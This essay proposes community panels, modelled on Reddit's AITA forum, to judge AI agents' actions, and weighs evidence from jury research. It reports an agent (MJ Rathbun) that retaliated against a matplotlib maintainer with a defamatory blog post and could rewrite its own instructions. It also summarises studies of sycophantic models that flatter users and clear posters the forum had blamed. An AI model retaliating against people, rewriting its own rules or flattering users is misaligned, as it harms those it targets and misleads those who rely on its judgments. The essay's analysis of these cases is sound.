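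### Measuring flattery against the forum

Researchers have also used AITA verdicts to measure sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter its user. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 2,000 posts whose top reply was YTA. The models cleared 42% of the posters on average, with a range of 18% to 65% across models. One poster had hung bags of rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 2,000 YTA posts, and they cleared the poster 51% of the time.

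Not all of that 51% is flattery. The human figure is 0% only because the researchers chose posts where the top reply blamed the poster. Many other commenters may have disagreed, and a model that sides with them isn't necessarily flattering anyone. A better test gives the model the same conflict twice, once from each side. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) treats clearing both sides as the clearest sign of sycophancy, because the two judgements contradict each other. According to van Nuenen and Sachdeva, earlier research found that models did this in nearly half of cases. Some of these results could still have an innocent explanation, because a model that may answer only YTA or NTA has to clear both sides if it thinks nobody was at fault.

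The 2025 study of eleven models also included two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering version rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who got a less flattering one, and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality. This is a good reason to look beyond users' ratings. A user may well give a high rating to an agent that took their side against someone else, and the other person has no way to rate it.

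*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, November 2026) tested three small models whose makers had released a copy from each stage of training. Most of the sycophancy was already there after the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Many researchers had blamed the next stage, preference training, in which developers adjust the model to produce answers that people prefer. On a social flattery test that drew partly on AITA posts, one model, OLMo 3, went from 53% after its initial training on text to 84% after imitation and 88% after preference training. The other two models' scores also jumped after imitation, then dropped slightly after preference training. Across the nine combinations of model and test, preference training raised the score in only four, by 4.2 points on average.

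The AITA part of that score measured whether the model comforted posters whom the forum had blamed, not whether it cleared them, so the study doesn't show at which stage models learn to give the wrong verdict. Yang and colleagues also point out that larger, preference-trained models wrote many of the example answers, which may have passed on the effects of that training. If the finding holds for large models, a developer who adds community verdicts only at the end of training will be working against habits the model learned earlier.

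### What sways the verdicts

The most obvious weakness of an AITA verdict is that only one side tells the story. The poster chooses what to include, and the other person in the dispute usually doesn't know the thread exists. This may partly explain the high share of NTA verdicts, although people who behaved badly may also be less inclined to ask.

Early votes are another problem because they can influence later ones. In *Social influence bias* (*Science*, 2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor describe a five-month experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. They secretly altered the ratings of comments chosen at random from a total of 101,281, so a comment's quality could not explain the results. MIT News reports that the next person to see a comment with an artificial up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up, and that such comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average. Artificial down-votes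 had no lasting effect because other users corrected them. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, adds that the false ratings changed people's opinions and did not merely attract different voters.

The size of the effect varies by topic and site. The *Science* experiment found it for stories about politics, business and culture but not for economics or general news. Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015), in *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, ran a similar test on Reddit posts. A random up-vote raised the final score by 11% on average, and a random down-vote lowered it by 5%, so later votes did not fully correct for the down-vote.

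These experiments measured popularity rather than moral verdicts, but AITA looks vulnerable to herding too. Between November 2022 and April 2023, the winning reply appeared on average 14.5 minutes after the post, although the bot waited 18 hours to count votes. An early reply has more time to collect votes even if nobody follows the crowd, and any herding would add to its lead. Since the top reply alone settles the verdict, a small early lead can decide the case. An operator who wanted a lenient verdict on an agent would need only a few friends to vote promptly for the right reply. Hiding the scores, and preferably the other replies, from each person until they have voted would remove most of this problem.

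The voters also aren't a representative sample of any wider population. About 22% of Americans say they visit Reddit, according to *A history of the advice genre on Reddit*, and AITA's voters are self-selected. A study of flattery in eleven models notes that its human answers probably reflect American norms. Botzer and colleagues looked for a gender skew in two related forums, where posters state their age and sex. A model they had trained on AITA replies classed the top reply as negative for 33% to 35% of men and about 27% of women. The difference may be due to prejudice, or the men may have described worse behaviour, and the data can't separate the two.

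### What would carry over to agents

The forum shows that large numbers of people will judge strangers' actions without pay and give reasons, and that a short list of labels is enough to organise their judgments. Its separate labels for "everyone was wrong" and "nobody was wrong" would suit disputes over agents, where the operator, the developer and the people who complain may all have contributed. The researchers' practice of keeping the full count of opinions is also worth copying, because a 51% verdict and a 99% verdict should not have the same effect on an agent.

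The subject matter transfers less well to AI agents. Yudkin and colleagues found that the most common dilemmas concerned what people owe to those they have a relationship with. A model could learn from such cases how to judge disputes over weddings and rent without learning whether an agent may delete a duplicate file or email a customer without asking. AITA's voters are also bystanders with no stake in the outcome. This helps them to be impartial, but a stranger wouldn't know, for example, that a software project leaves easy bugs for newcomers. The affected community would know this, but it would be judging a case in which it was the injured party.

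On AITA, the person being judged posts the story. With agents, the person harmed would more often post it, so the story would be slanted against the agent instead of in its favor. TomWikiAssist's blog post about its block was closer to the AITA pattern because it was the accused party's own account, and it left out the agent's complaint against the editors. Wikipedia's public edit history allowed others to notice the omission, but AITA voters have no similar record to check. A voter who needs more evidence can choose INFO, but only the poster is likely to answer, and INFO makes up just 2% of final verdicts even though voters have almost never heard from the other side. A panel with an action log could look up many of the missing facts, and it could invite the operator and the people affected to reply before it voted.

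AITA verdicts are also about blame, while a community verdict on an agent is about whether its action was acceptable. People usually consider intent when they decide whether someone is an asshole. An agent that wipes a shared folder because its operator gave it a misleading instruction may deserve no blame, but the people who lost their files would still want it never to do that again. An NTA vote in this case would be a fair judgment of blame, but it would be a harmful training signal.

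## Choosing the cases, the evidence and the judges

AITA gets its cases from people who want a verdict on their own behaviour. People who run agents have little reason to submit their agents' actions, so a system for judging agents needs another source of cases. It could use complaints, random samples of actions from agents' logs, or actions that agents themselves flag as doubtful.

### Complaints, samples and flags

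Complaints are easy to collect, and they come from people who know that something went wrong. But before complaining, a harmed person has to notice the harm, realise that an agent caused it, find out where to complain and decide that complaining is worth the trouble. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 30% of victims notice the harm, half of those realise an agent was responsible, and a fifth of those complain. Only 3% of harms then reach a panel, and they are unlikely to be typical. For example, a job applicant whose message an agent wrongly filed as spam will probably assume that the employer wasn't interested.

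Random sampling doesn't depend on victims noticing anything. It is also the only one of these methods that can show how often agents act badly, and it supplies the ordinary, acceptable actions that a collection of disputes lacks. But it often misses rare harms. If one action in 10,000 does serious damage, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one, and raising the chance to 95% takes a sample of about 30,000, which is more than any panel could judge. Organisers can instead sample risky actions more heavily and correct for this when they estimate the overall rate of bad actions. For example, if they sample one deletion in 100 and one routine edit in 10,000, each deletion should count a hundredth as much as each edit.

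Judges can miss a harm even when the action that caused it is in the sample, because the log may not include the relevant facts. The log shows that the agent filed the applicant's message as spam, for example, but not that the applicant was well qualified. To find such harms, someone would have to contact the people affected by at least some of the sampled actions and ask what happened to them.

An agent that flags its own actions could raise a case before anyone is hurt. But it can flag only what it recognises as doubtful, so it misses the mistakes it is confident about. Training on the verdicts could make this worse, because a model may learn to flag less if panels condemn many flagged actions and judge few unflagged ones. A flag should therefore never count against the agent, and organisers should also check random samples of the actions it did not flag.

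### Why disputed cases are unusual

Hart observed that clear cases rarely reach a court. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, turned this idea into a model, which Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025), explain with numbers. Imagine placing every dispute on a line according to how careless the defendant was, with the legal standard at one point on the line. The plaintiff wins every case beyond that point. Both sides know the standard, but each can only estimate where their own case lies. They go to trial when

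*Pₚ − P_d > (C − S) ÷ J*

where *Pₚ* is the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff will win, *P_d* is the defendant's estimate of the same chance, *C* is what a trial would cost the two sides together, *S* is what settling would cost them, and *J* is the sum at stake. If $100,000 is at stake and a trial costs $20,000 more than a settlement, the two estimates have to differ by more than 20 percentage points.

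A disagreement about the facts matters most when the case is near the legal standard. Suppose the plaintiff thinks the case lies exactly at the standard, and the defendant places it lower by one standard deviation of the parties' errors. The plaintiff then estimates a 50% chance of winning, while the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at 16%. The gap is 34 points, so they go to trial. If both place the case two standard deviations lower, their estimates are about 2% and 0.1%. The gap is then only about 2 points, so they settle. Clear cases on either side of the standard therefore settle, and the cases that go to trial cluster around it.

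Priest and Klein's more famous prediction was that plaintiffs would win about half of all trials under certain conditions. According to Klerman and Lee, that prediction has only modest support, but a large body of evidence confirms that tried cases are not a random sample of disputes. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) draws the same conclusions from the evidence.

Something similar probably happens with agents, although complaining is much easier than suing, so the filter may be weaker. If an agent's edit is obviously bad, its operator may apologise and let a volunteer undo it, and if the edit is obviously fine, nobody objects. The remaining disputes help locate the limit of what a community will tolerate, but they are a poor guide to how often agents exceed it.

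The model also predicts that the side with more at stake will win more than half of the trials, and tests have partly confirmed this. A developer that fears a verdict will affect every copy of its AI model has far more at stake than a volunteer with one complaint. It would benefit from settling the complaints it expects to lose and fighting the ones it expects to win. The resulting verdicts would make its agents look better than they are.

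### The matplotlib case

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, the Python plotting library, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Like TomWikiAssist, it ran on OpenClaw. Willison (2026) recounts in *12th February 2026* that the change was a small speed improvement, made in response to a task the maintainers had labelled "Good first issue". Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request.

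Shambaugh told the story in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, The Shamblog. The first post, which jmason.ie excerpts, explains that matplotlib gets about 130 million downloads a month and that poor code from AI tools had been straining its maintainers, so they required a human who understood the change to be involved in any new code. Shambaugh had also reserved this task for beginners. He had spent longer describing and measuring the improvement than he would have spent making it, so that a newcomer could learn by doing it.

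The agent replied with a link to an article of about 1,100 words on its own blog, in which it attacked Shambaugh by name and accused him of prejudice. It had researched him but got some facts wrong. Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a reply because he wanted readers to have his account before the agent's version spread. The agent later posted an apology but left the article up.

For days nobody knew who was running the agent. Using a method a reader had sent him, Shambaugh collected the account's public activity and found that it had been active day and night for 59 hours and had published the article eight hours in. In a later post on The Shamblog, he wrote that this was good evidence that the agent was acting on its own.

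The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In a statement that The Shamblog quotes, the operator said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported a comment, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the article or reading it before publication. After the agent told them about the negative reaction, they wrote only that it should "act more professional". They kept it running for six days after the article appeared and didn't explain why.

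The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, a file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality and that the agent itself can edit. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had written the article without the operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human posing as an agent had written it.

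Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent. These comments generally appeared where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog, and less where people had read his own post or the full discussion on GitHub. This is an interested party's impression rather than a count, and the pattern could also arise because people who share an agent's article gather in places already friendly to agents. Still, it is reason enough that a panel should not get its first account of a case from one of the parties.

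### What a fair case file contains

A case file should start with the full action log. In the matplotlib case only the public part was available, which showed what the agent did on GitHub but not the operator's messages or the text the model produced as it worked. We can't tell from the 59 hours of activity who was in charge when the article was written. In an interview for the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh said that the article accounted for only an hour or two and that someone could have been steering the agent for part of the time.

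The file also needs a dated copy of each version of the agent's instructions. The operator said they didn't know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added to SOUL.md or changed. If the operator wrote them, the article was a foreseeable result of the operator's choices. If the agent added them, a panel would want to know why the agent could rewrite its own instructions without anyone checking.

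A panel should judge the agent on what it knew or could have found out. MJ Rathbun could have looked up matplotlib's rule on new code, and a full log would show whether it did. It could not have known that the maintainers would later decide the improvement was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth adding. That decision makes the rejection look better in hindsight but has no bearing on whether the agent should have offered the code. Organisers should leave the decision out of the file when they ask a panel that question, just as they may want to hide how an action turned out.

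The affected party's account provides information that logs don't contain. Without Shambaugh's explanation, a stranger would see an easy task that nobody had done and a maintainer who refused free help. But his account is incomplete too. If he had accepted the code, the person who lost out would have been a beginner who never saw the task and so would never have complained. A panel's organisers would have to think of that beginner themselves, or ask the maintainers who else used such tasks.

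Finally, few panel members will read 59 hours of activity, so most will rely on a summary, and the file should name whoever wrote it. Summaries can mislead. The news site Ars Technica withdrew its article on the case and admitted that an AI tool had made up quotations the article attributed to Shambaugh. A slanted retelling is harder to catch than an invented quotation, and with AITA posts a change in point of view was often enough to alter a model's verdict. Both sides should be able to correct a summary before the panel sees it, and each statement in it should link to the relevant part of the log. Organisers could also give half the panel the agent's side first and the other half the affected party's side first, then check whether the order made a difference.

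### One action, several questions

Whether an action was wrong, whether it was reasonable and whether it was authorised are different questions, and a panel that answers only one of them can mislead people who use its verdict. The matplotlib case contains at least two actions to judge. The answers below assume that the operator's account is true.

| Question | Offering the code | Publishing the article |
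|---|---|---|
| Was it authorised? | The operator had asked for such offers, but the project's rule did not allow them without a human involved. | The operator had told the agent to blog and to respond as it liked, but had not approved this text. |
| Was it reasonable? | Perhaps, if the agent had looked for a rule and not found one. | Hardly. Nothing in the task required an attack on a volunteer, and the agent could have checked its facts. |
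| Was it wrong? | Only mildly. It cost a volunteer some time. | Yes. It put a person's reputation at risk in order to win an argument over code. |

If a developer trained a model on a single verdict of "unacceptable" for the whole episode, the model might learn to stop offering code, when it should learn not to retaliate after a refusal.

The answer also depends on whom the panel is judging. The operator let an agent with instructions to hold its ground publish articles the operator hadn't read, and did not step in when the agent asked how to respond or when it reported the anger it had caused. A panel could reasonably find the operator careless whatever it thought of the agent. Responsibility is harder to assign among the developers. The operator switched among models from several companies, so it isn't clear whose model wrote the article. The makers of OpenClaw also had some part in it,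 since their default SOUL.md invites an agent to rewrite the file as it learns who it is.

Shambaugh's three possibilities would lead to different verdicts. If the operator ordered the article, the operator deserves most of the blame, although a developer may still want its model to refuse such orders. If a human wrote it, there is no agent action to judge. A voting form should therefore have separate questions about the agent, the operator and the developer, each with a "cannot tell" option. A developer could then train on the answers about the agent without teaching the model the panel's opinion of its operator.

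### Who counts as affected

Political theorists have long debated the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The principle is appealing here because the people who clean up after an agent usually had no part in choosing its instructions. But someone has to decide who is affected before anyone can vote, and the principle doesn't specify who that should be. This is known as the boundary problem.

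In the matplotlib case, one could draw the boundary around Shambaugh alone. Wider boundaries would add the other maintainers, then the beginners they had saved the task for, then the library's many users, who would gain slightly from faster code. Maintainers of other projects also had an interest, because the agent was offering code to them too. Each wider boundary brings in people with less at stake, who would soon outnumber the people with the most at stake.

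The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that who is affected by a decision depends partly on what is decided. He argued that giving a vote to everyone who might be affected would therefore give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. Similarly, who is affected by a verdict on an agent depends on how the verdict is used. Suspending one GitHub account affects a few projects and one operator, while training a model on the verdict affects everyone who deals with that model. So it makes sense to let the community where the action happened decide what to do about the agent there, and to require a broader panel before a developer trains on the verdict.

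### Volunteers, lots and reserved seats

Open voting, in which anyone who turns up can judge, is fast and attracts people who care, but a few of them may do most of the judging. Kwan, Yang and Zhang's *Crowd-judging on Two-sided Platforms* studies the volunteer jury that settles disputes between buyers and sellers on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. Jurors must have been registered for over a year and have a good credit history on the site. From June 2016 to February 2018, more than 155,500 of them cast 6.2 million votes on over 630,000 cases. The median case took 73 minutes to collect enough votes, while the company's staff normally needed three or four business days. The busiest tenth of jurors cast more than 90% of the votes.

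Taobao's sellers complained that the jury was biased, since 80% of jurors were buyers. They had a point, because in the same dispute a juror who was a seller was about 10% more likely than a buyer to side with the seller. Among new jurors the gap was as large as 23 percentage points, but it shrank by 95% once they had a typical amount of experience. The gap also grew when jurors saw the majority keep ruling against their own side. In simulations, the bias changed the outcome of no more than 2% of cases, which is a reassuringly small share but up to 12,600 of the 630,000 disputes.

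Enlarging the panels by raising the number of votes needed to win from seven to 16 reduced the affected outcomes by only 4% to 17%, while the time per case could double, because larger panels included more beginners. Sending unclear cases to experienced jurors and clear ones to beginners worked better, reducing the affected outcomes by 40% or more. These were disputes between people over purchases, but if panels on agents behave similarly, their early verdicts will be the most partisan, because no juror will have any experience yet. Developers should therefore be slow to train on those early verdicts.

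Choosing panel members by lot, known as sortition, prevents a few regulars from taking over. *Adversarial Selection* (2026) describes how federal courts in the United States must draw jurors at random under a written plan meant to produce a fair cross-section of the local community. Lawyers can then remove some of those drawn. The paper cites research by Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, who found that the make-up of the pool affected outcomes much more than a simple comparison of the seated juries would suggest. The list from which organisers draw names therefore deserves as much scrutiny as the draw. No such list exists for panels that judge agents' actions, and the people on it would be very different depending on whether it came from GitHub accounts, matplotlib's contributors or a national population register.

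A fair draw can still produce an unbalanced panel if people are free to decline. Suppose a fifth of the people on the list are enthusiastic about agents, and 20% of them accept an invitation, compared with 5% of the others. Enthusiasts would then make up half of those who accept. Organisers can reduce the problem by paying members, keeping the task short and drawing replacements from the groups that declined most.

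Random selection also tends to miss small groups. If maintainers are 1% of the list, a panel of 12 has an 89% chance of including none of them. Reserving seats solves this, but someone has to choose which groups get seats and who fills them, and a group's most active members may not represent the rest. Reserved seats also risk making the injured party a judge in its own case. In the matplotlib case, Shambaugh could sensibly give evidence without voting, while some seats go to maintainers of other projects, who would understand the burden but were not the target. The remaining members could be drawn at random from people who use or encounter agents.

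### Brigading and fake accounts

Brigading is when people organise elsewhere and arrive together to swing a vote. Suppose that 400 regular members of a forum vote 240 to 160 that an agent's action was unacceptable. If 250 of the operator's supporters then vote, the verdict changes to acceptable, by 410 to 240. Supporters may also have money at stake. Within an hour or two of the matplotlib story going viral, someone created a cryptocurrency called RATHBUN, which Shambaugh thought was probably the work of opportunists with no connection to the agent.

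One person can also vote many times through fake accounts, and agents make it much easier to run such accounts convincingly. An OpenClaw agent called Ember commented on Shambaugh's second post under its own name, with its owner's help. One reader called the comment slop, and another defended reading it. Ember disclosed that it was an agent, but other agents may not. People can also pose as agents. A study that Shambaugh cites estimated that 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents, came from humans doing so.

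Sortition, or choosing judges at random, is a strong defence against a crowd that arrives for one case. If the same 250 supporters belong to a pool of 10,000 people, the chance that they take seven of the 12 seats on a random panel is less than one in 100 million. The chance that at least one of them gets a seat is still 26%, which matters if the panel discusses the case before voting.

Random selection does much less against fake accounts if organisers draw from accounts rather than people. An attacker whose fake accounts make up 40% of the pool wins a majority of the 12 seats about 16% of the time. To prevent this, organisers would have to check that each account belongs to a different person, which costs money and puts off people with good reasons to stay anonymous. Requiring accounts to be a year old, as Taobao does, makes an attack more expensive without asking for anyone's name.

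A draw also doesn't protect members from pressure once they are chosen, so organisers should keep their names private until the verdict. *Digital Jurors Social Media Communal Content Moderation as Civic Participation* (2025) describes blind voting on the Chinese platforms Douyin and Weibo. Blind voting stops members from copying one another, but not from following instructions they received beforehand. An AI company that chooses the cases, writes the summaries and pays the panel can also shape the verdicts without interfering with the draw.

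### Which panels people accept

Research on whether people regard such panels as legitimate comes from content moderation, where the question is whether a post should stay up. Jenny Fan and Amy Zhang's *Digital Juries* (2020) had 82 people serve on online juries of six. Some juries voted independently, and others discussed the case in a chatroom first. Participants rated both kinds of jury fairer and more legitimate than the usual arrangement, in which the platform simply announces its decision, but not more effective. They disagreed about whether a jury's decision should bind the platform or only advise it.

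A later study that Zhang worked on was less encouraging. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed 93 American Facebook users decisions on divisive posts and told them that a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users had made each one. The researchers had assigned both the decisions and the deciders at random. They expected the jury to seem most legitimate, but the expert panel scored 1.7 points higher than the jury on a 20-point range, and the jury did no better than the algorithm. Many participants worried that jurors would impose their own views or that nobody had vetted them.

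The two results are compatible because Fan and Zhang's participants had served on a jury and compared it with having no say, while Pan and colleagues asked bystanders to compare a jury with experts after reading a short description of each. Most people who hear about a verdict on an agent will be bystanders.

A much larger survey suggests that the design of the jury matters. Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, asked 3,000 Americans to rate the legitimacy of panels that decide whether online content is misleading, imagining that they disagreed with the decision. On a seven-point scale, subject experts scored 4.17, and a nationally representative jury of three laypeople with no special qualifications scored about 0.7 lower. With 30 members, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and a chance to discuss the case, the representative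 jury scored 4.21, level with the experts. Increasing the jury from 30 members to 3,000 did not raise its score. Republicans preferred the best lay juries to the best expert panels, while Democrats preferred the experts.

The head of the social media company scored about as low as a coin flip and lower than an algorithm. If people feel the same way about AI companies, a developer that judges its own agents will have trouble persuading anyone who disagrees with the result. But even a well-designed panel can only partly solve this problem. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, participants' ratings of a decision's legitimacy differed by up to 7.4 points depending on whether they agreed with it, over four times the difference between experts and jurors.

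## How panels reach a verdict and how reliable they are

Whether people accept a verdict is not a reliable guide to how well the panel reached it, so organisers also need to know how reliable panels are. In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet proved that a majority can be right much more often than any of its members.

### Condorcet's theorem

The theorem concerns a group that votes between two answers, exactly one of which is right. It assumes that every voter has the same chance *p* of choosing the right answer and that the votes are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. For an odd number of voters *n*, the chance that the majority is right is

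*P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ*

where *C(n, k)* is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*, and the sum covers every *k* larger than half of *n*. If each juror is right 60% of the time, a majority of eleven is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

By the same arithmetic, adding jurors makes the verdict less reliable when each juror is right less than half the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of eleven is right about 25% of the time. Jurors can easily be worse than a coin flip on a particular kind of question. At matplotlib, maintainers left easy tasks undone for a reason other than lack of time, but most people who have never worked on a volunteer software project would probably guess that time was the reason. A larger panel of such people would have made the same wrong guess with more confidence.

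### Shared error

Jurors who read the same file tend to make the same mistakes. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the jurors' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. A panel of *n* jurors then carries only as much information as

*n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, eleven jurors are worth 11 ÷ 4, or 2.75. In a common statistical model of shared error, the beta-binomial, their majority is right about 63% of the time, hardly better than one juror alone. Enlarging the panel barely helps, because its worth can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ. A thousand jurors with the same correlation are worth about 3.3.

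People on a panel judging an agent's action are likely to share some errors, for reasons such as reading the same slanted summary or knowing how the action turned out. If a summary misleads nearly everyone in one case out of five, adding more readers cannot make the panel right much more than 80% of the time, but adding a second summary by a different writer might. If organisers used copies of a single AI model as jurors, the copies would share even more of their errors.

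Dietrich (2008) argued that no single way of understanding the probabilities justifies both of the jury theorem's assumptions, competence and independence. Roughly, if we consider one case with its particular evidence, the jurors' votes may be independent, but when that evidence is misleading, each juror is more likely to be wrong than right. If we average over many cases, the typical juror may well be right more than half the time, but the votes are no longer independent, because jurors tend to be wrong on the same cases. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, called this tension fundamental and also questioned the conclusion that huge groups are infallible.

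### What counts as a right verdict

Condorcet's theorem assumes that a right answer exists before anyone votes. Some questions about agents have one, such as whether MJ Rathbun looked up matplotlib's rule before it offered its code. The theorem is harder to apply to whether the offer was acceptable, because the community's own view is supposed to be the standard.

One solution is to call a verdict right if it matches what the whole affected community would say after reading the full file. The panel is then a sample, like the people in an opinion poll. If 60% of the community would find an action unacceptable, a random panel of eleven reaches the same verdict 75% of the time. This is Condorcet's calculation again, except that 0.6 is now the share of people who hold a view rather than a juror's chance of being correct.

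Treated as a random sample of the community, a panel reliably matches the majority when most people agree, but does little better than chance when they are almost evenly split. If 90% of the community would condemn the action, a panel of eleven almost always will too. If 51% would, a panel of eleven matches the majority about 53% of the time, and a panel of 101 only 58%. Those misses matter less than they might seem to, since a community split 51 to 49 has hardly reached a verdict. The harm comes from recording only "unacceptable" and discarding the split. But a panel of eleven can't measure the split well. If 60% of the community would condemn the action, the margin of error is about 29 percentage points either way, and reducing it to five points would take a panel of about 370.

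Some people will reject this definition because a whole community can be wrong, for instance through prejudice. If so, a perfectly representative panel would repeat the community's mistake, and neither the theorem nor a larger sample could correct it. A community's verdicts therefore need some outside check, such as a written specification that rules out certain grounds for condemning anyone.

### How often judges and juries agree

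Researchers face the same difficulty with courts. They usually can't find out whether a defendant was guilty, so they compare the jury's verdict with a second opinion. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked 555 judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal trials that juries had decided in the 1950s. In *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (2005), Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues repeated part of the study with 318 serious criminal trials in four American courts in 2000 and 2001. The judges recorded their own verdicts before they heard the jury's.

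| Trials | Both convict | Both acquit | Only the judge would convict | Only the jury convicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 64% | 14% | 19% | 3% |
| 2000–2001 | 62% | 13% | 19% | 6% |

Judge and jury agreed in 78% of the earlier trials and 75% of the later ones, counting half of the hung juries as convictions and half as acquittals. The stability of this rate over almost 50 years is more impressive than the rate itself. In the later trials, the judges would have convicted 81% of defendants, and the juries convicted 68%. Two people who convicted at those rates without looking at the evidence would agree about 61% of the time. If every case has a right answer, either the judge or the jury was wrong in each of the 25% of later trials where they disagreed, so their error rates must add up to at least 25%.

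Agreement also depended on the strength of the evidence. It was 86% where the judges rated the case for conviction as strong and 70% where they rated it as middling. Panels judging agents' actions should expect agreement closer to 70%, because the disputes that reach them tend to lie near the limit of what people will tolerate.

Agreement in the four courts ranged from 64% in Washington, DC, to 89% in Maricopa County, Arizona. Eisenberg and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from these differences, since prosecutors and defence lawyers in each place may send a different mix of cases to trial.

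In most disagreements, the jury was more lenient. Eisenberg and colleagues concluded that juries want stronger evidence than judges do before they convict. When judges rated the evidence at the midpoint of a seven-point scale, they would have convicted about 65% of defendants, while juries convicted about half. Kalven and Zeisel proposed another explanation, which *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) describes. When the evidence is close, it "liberates" jurors to act on values that the law doesn't contain. That is closer to the purpose of a panel on an agent's action, though a court may regard it as a defect. The developer already has the written rules and wants to learn what they leave out.

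If juries and judges apply different thresholds to the same evidence, a panel needs to know how sure it should be, but telling it in words may not work. Eisenberg and colleagues cite an older survey that asked judges and jurors to express two legal standards of proof as percentages. Judges required 89% certainty for "beyond reasonable doubt" and 61% for the weaker standard used in civil cases, while jurors required 79% and 77%. Only 25 jurors took part, and other researchers doubt that real juries distinguish so little between the two standards. Still, a developer may want stronger support before training on a verdict than before pausing an agent. Requiring a larger share of the votes for training would be safer than relying on a sterner instruction.

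### Who sits on the panel

Jury research offers unusually good evidence that a panel's composition can change its verdict. *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2010) studied more than 700 felony trials in two Florida counties between 2000 and 2010. The pool of residents from which lawyers picked a jury varied by chance from day to day, so the researchers could compare trials almost as if they had assigned the pools at random. A typical pool had 27 people and produced six jurors, according to Queen Mary University of London's *All white juries in parts of the US convict black defendants more*.

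ABA Journal's *Juries Pulled from All-White Jury Pools Convict Black Defendants More Often* reports that juries from all-white pools convicted 81% of Black defendants and 66% of white ones. When the pool contained at least one Black person, the rates were 71% and 73%.

The effect didn't require a Black juror on the final panel. Lawyers can remove a limited number of people without giving a reason, and a prosecutor who uses a removal on a Black candidate has one fewer to use on somebody else with similar views. This mechanism wouldn't operate if organisers drew a panel by lot and allowed no removals. The study is also relevant to treating the community's view as the standard, because verdicts on Black defendants in the same two counties differed greatly depending on who happened to turn up for jury duty. A panel from a narrow pool therefore can't speak for its community, however carefully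 it deliberates.

In *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making* (2006), the psychologist Samuel Sommers had 200 people serve on six-person mock juries, some all white and others with four white and two Black members. He showed them the trial of a Black man accused of sexual assault. The mixed juries talked for longer, covered more of the facts and made fewer factual mistakes. Some of the improvement came from the white members, who were less inclined to convict even before discussion began. Perhaps they prepared more carefully because they expected disagreement.

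No one has run the equivalent experiment on panels that judge agents' actions, where the relevant division might be between people who run agents and people who deal with the problems agents cause. Sommers's result is some reason to include both groups, even if neither changes the other's mind. The size of the effect could be very different, because race in an American courtroom has a history that attitudes to software don't.

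### What discussion does to a verdict

Discussion lets panel members share what they know. One remark from a maintainer about a project's customs may be more useful than any number of votes. But discussion also makes members' errors more alike, because one confident but mistaken speaker can persuade everyone.

David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman measured the effect in *Deliberating About Dollars* (2000). More than 3,000 people eligible for jury service sat on over 500 mock juries of six. Each person privately judged a case in which a company had harmed someone. Some juries then agreed on a rating of how severely to punish the company, and others on a sum in punitive damages, which a defendant pays as punishment on top of compensation.

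Discussion made the ratings more extreme. When members had initially favoured a light punishment, the jury's rating was usually even lighter, and when they had favoured a heavy one, it was heavier. Discussion mostly raised the money awards. In 27% of juries, the final award was at least as high as the highest sum any member had wanted beforehand. The researchers suggested that arguments for a larger award are easier to make. Discussion also made the awards even less predictable from one jury to another, though one might expect it to average out people's odd opinions.

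A panel that talks first and votes once would therefore mislead a developer about how strongly people object. The evidence comes closer to settling when panels should vote than any other procedural choice. Members should vote privately both before and after discussion, and the organisers should keep both counts. The first vote is the better estimate of what the wider community thinks, while the second is better informed. If the result shifts a lot between them, the organisers should find out whether a new fact or a forceful speaker caused it.

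It is less clear whether panels should deliberate at all. Kalven and Zeisel found that the majority on a jury's first ballot prevailed in about nine cases out of ten, which led some scholars to call deliberation pointless. A panel judging an AI agent's actions could probably skip deliberation in easy cases. Deliberation is worth the time when the first vote is close or when some members know facts missing from the case file.

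### Majority or unanimity

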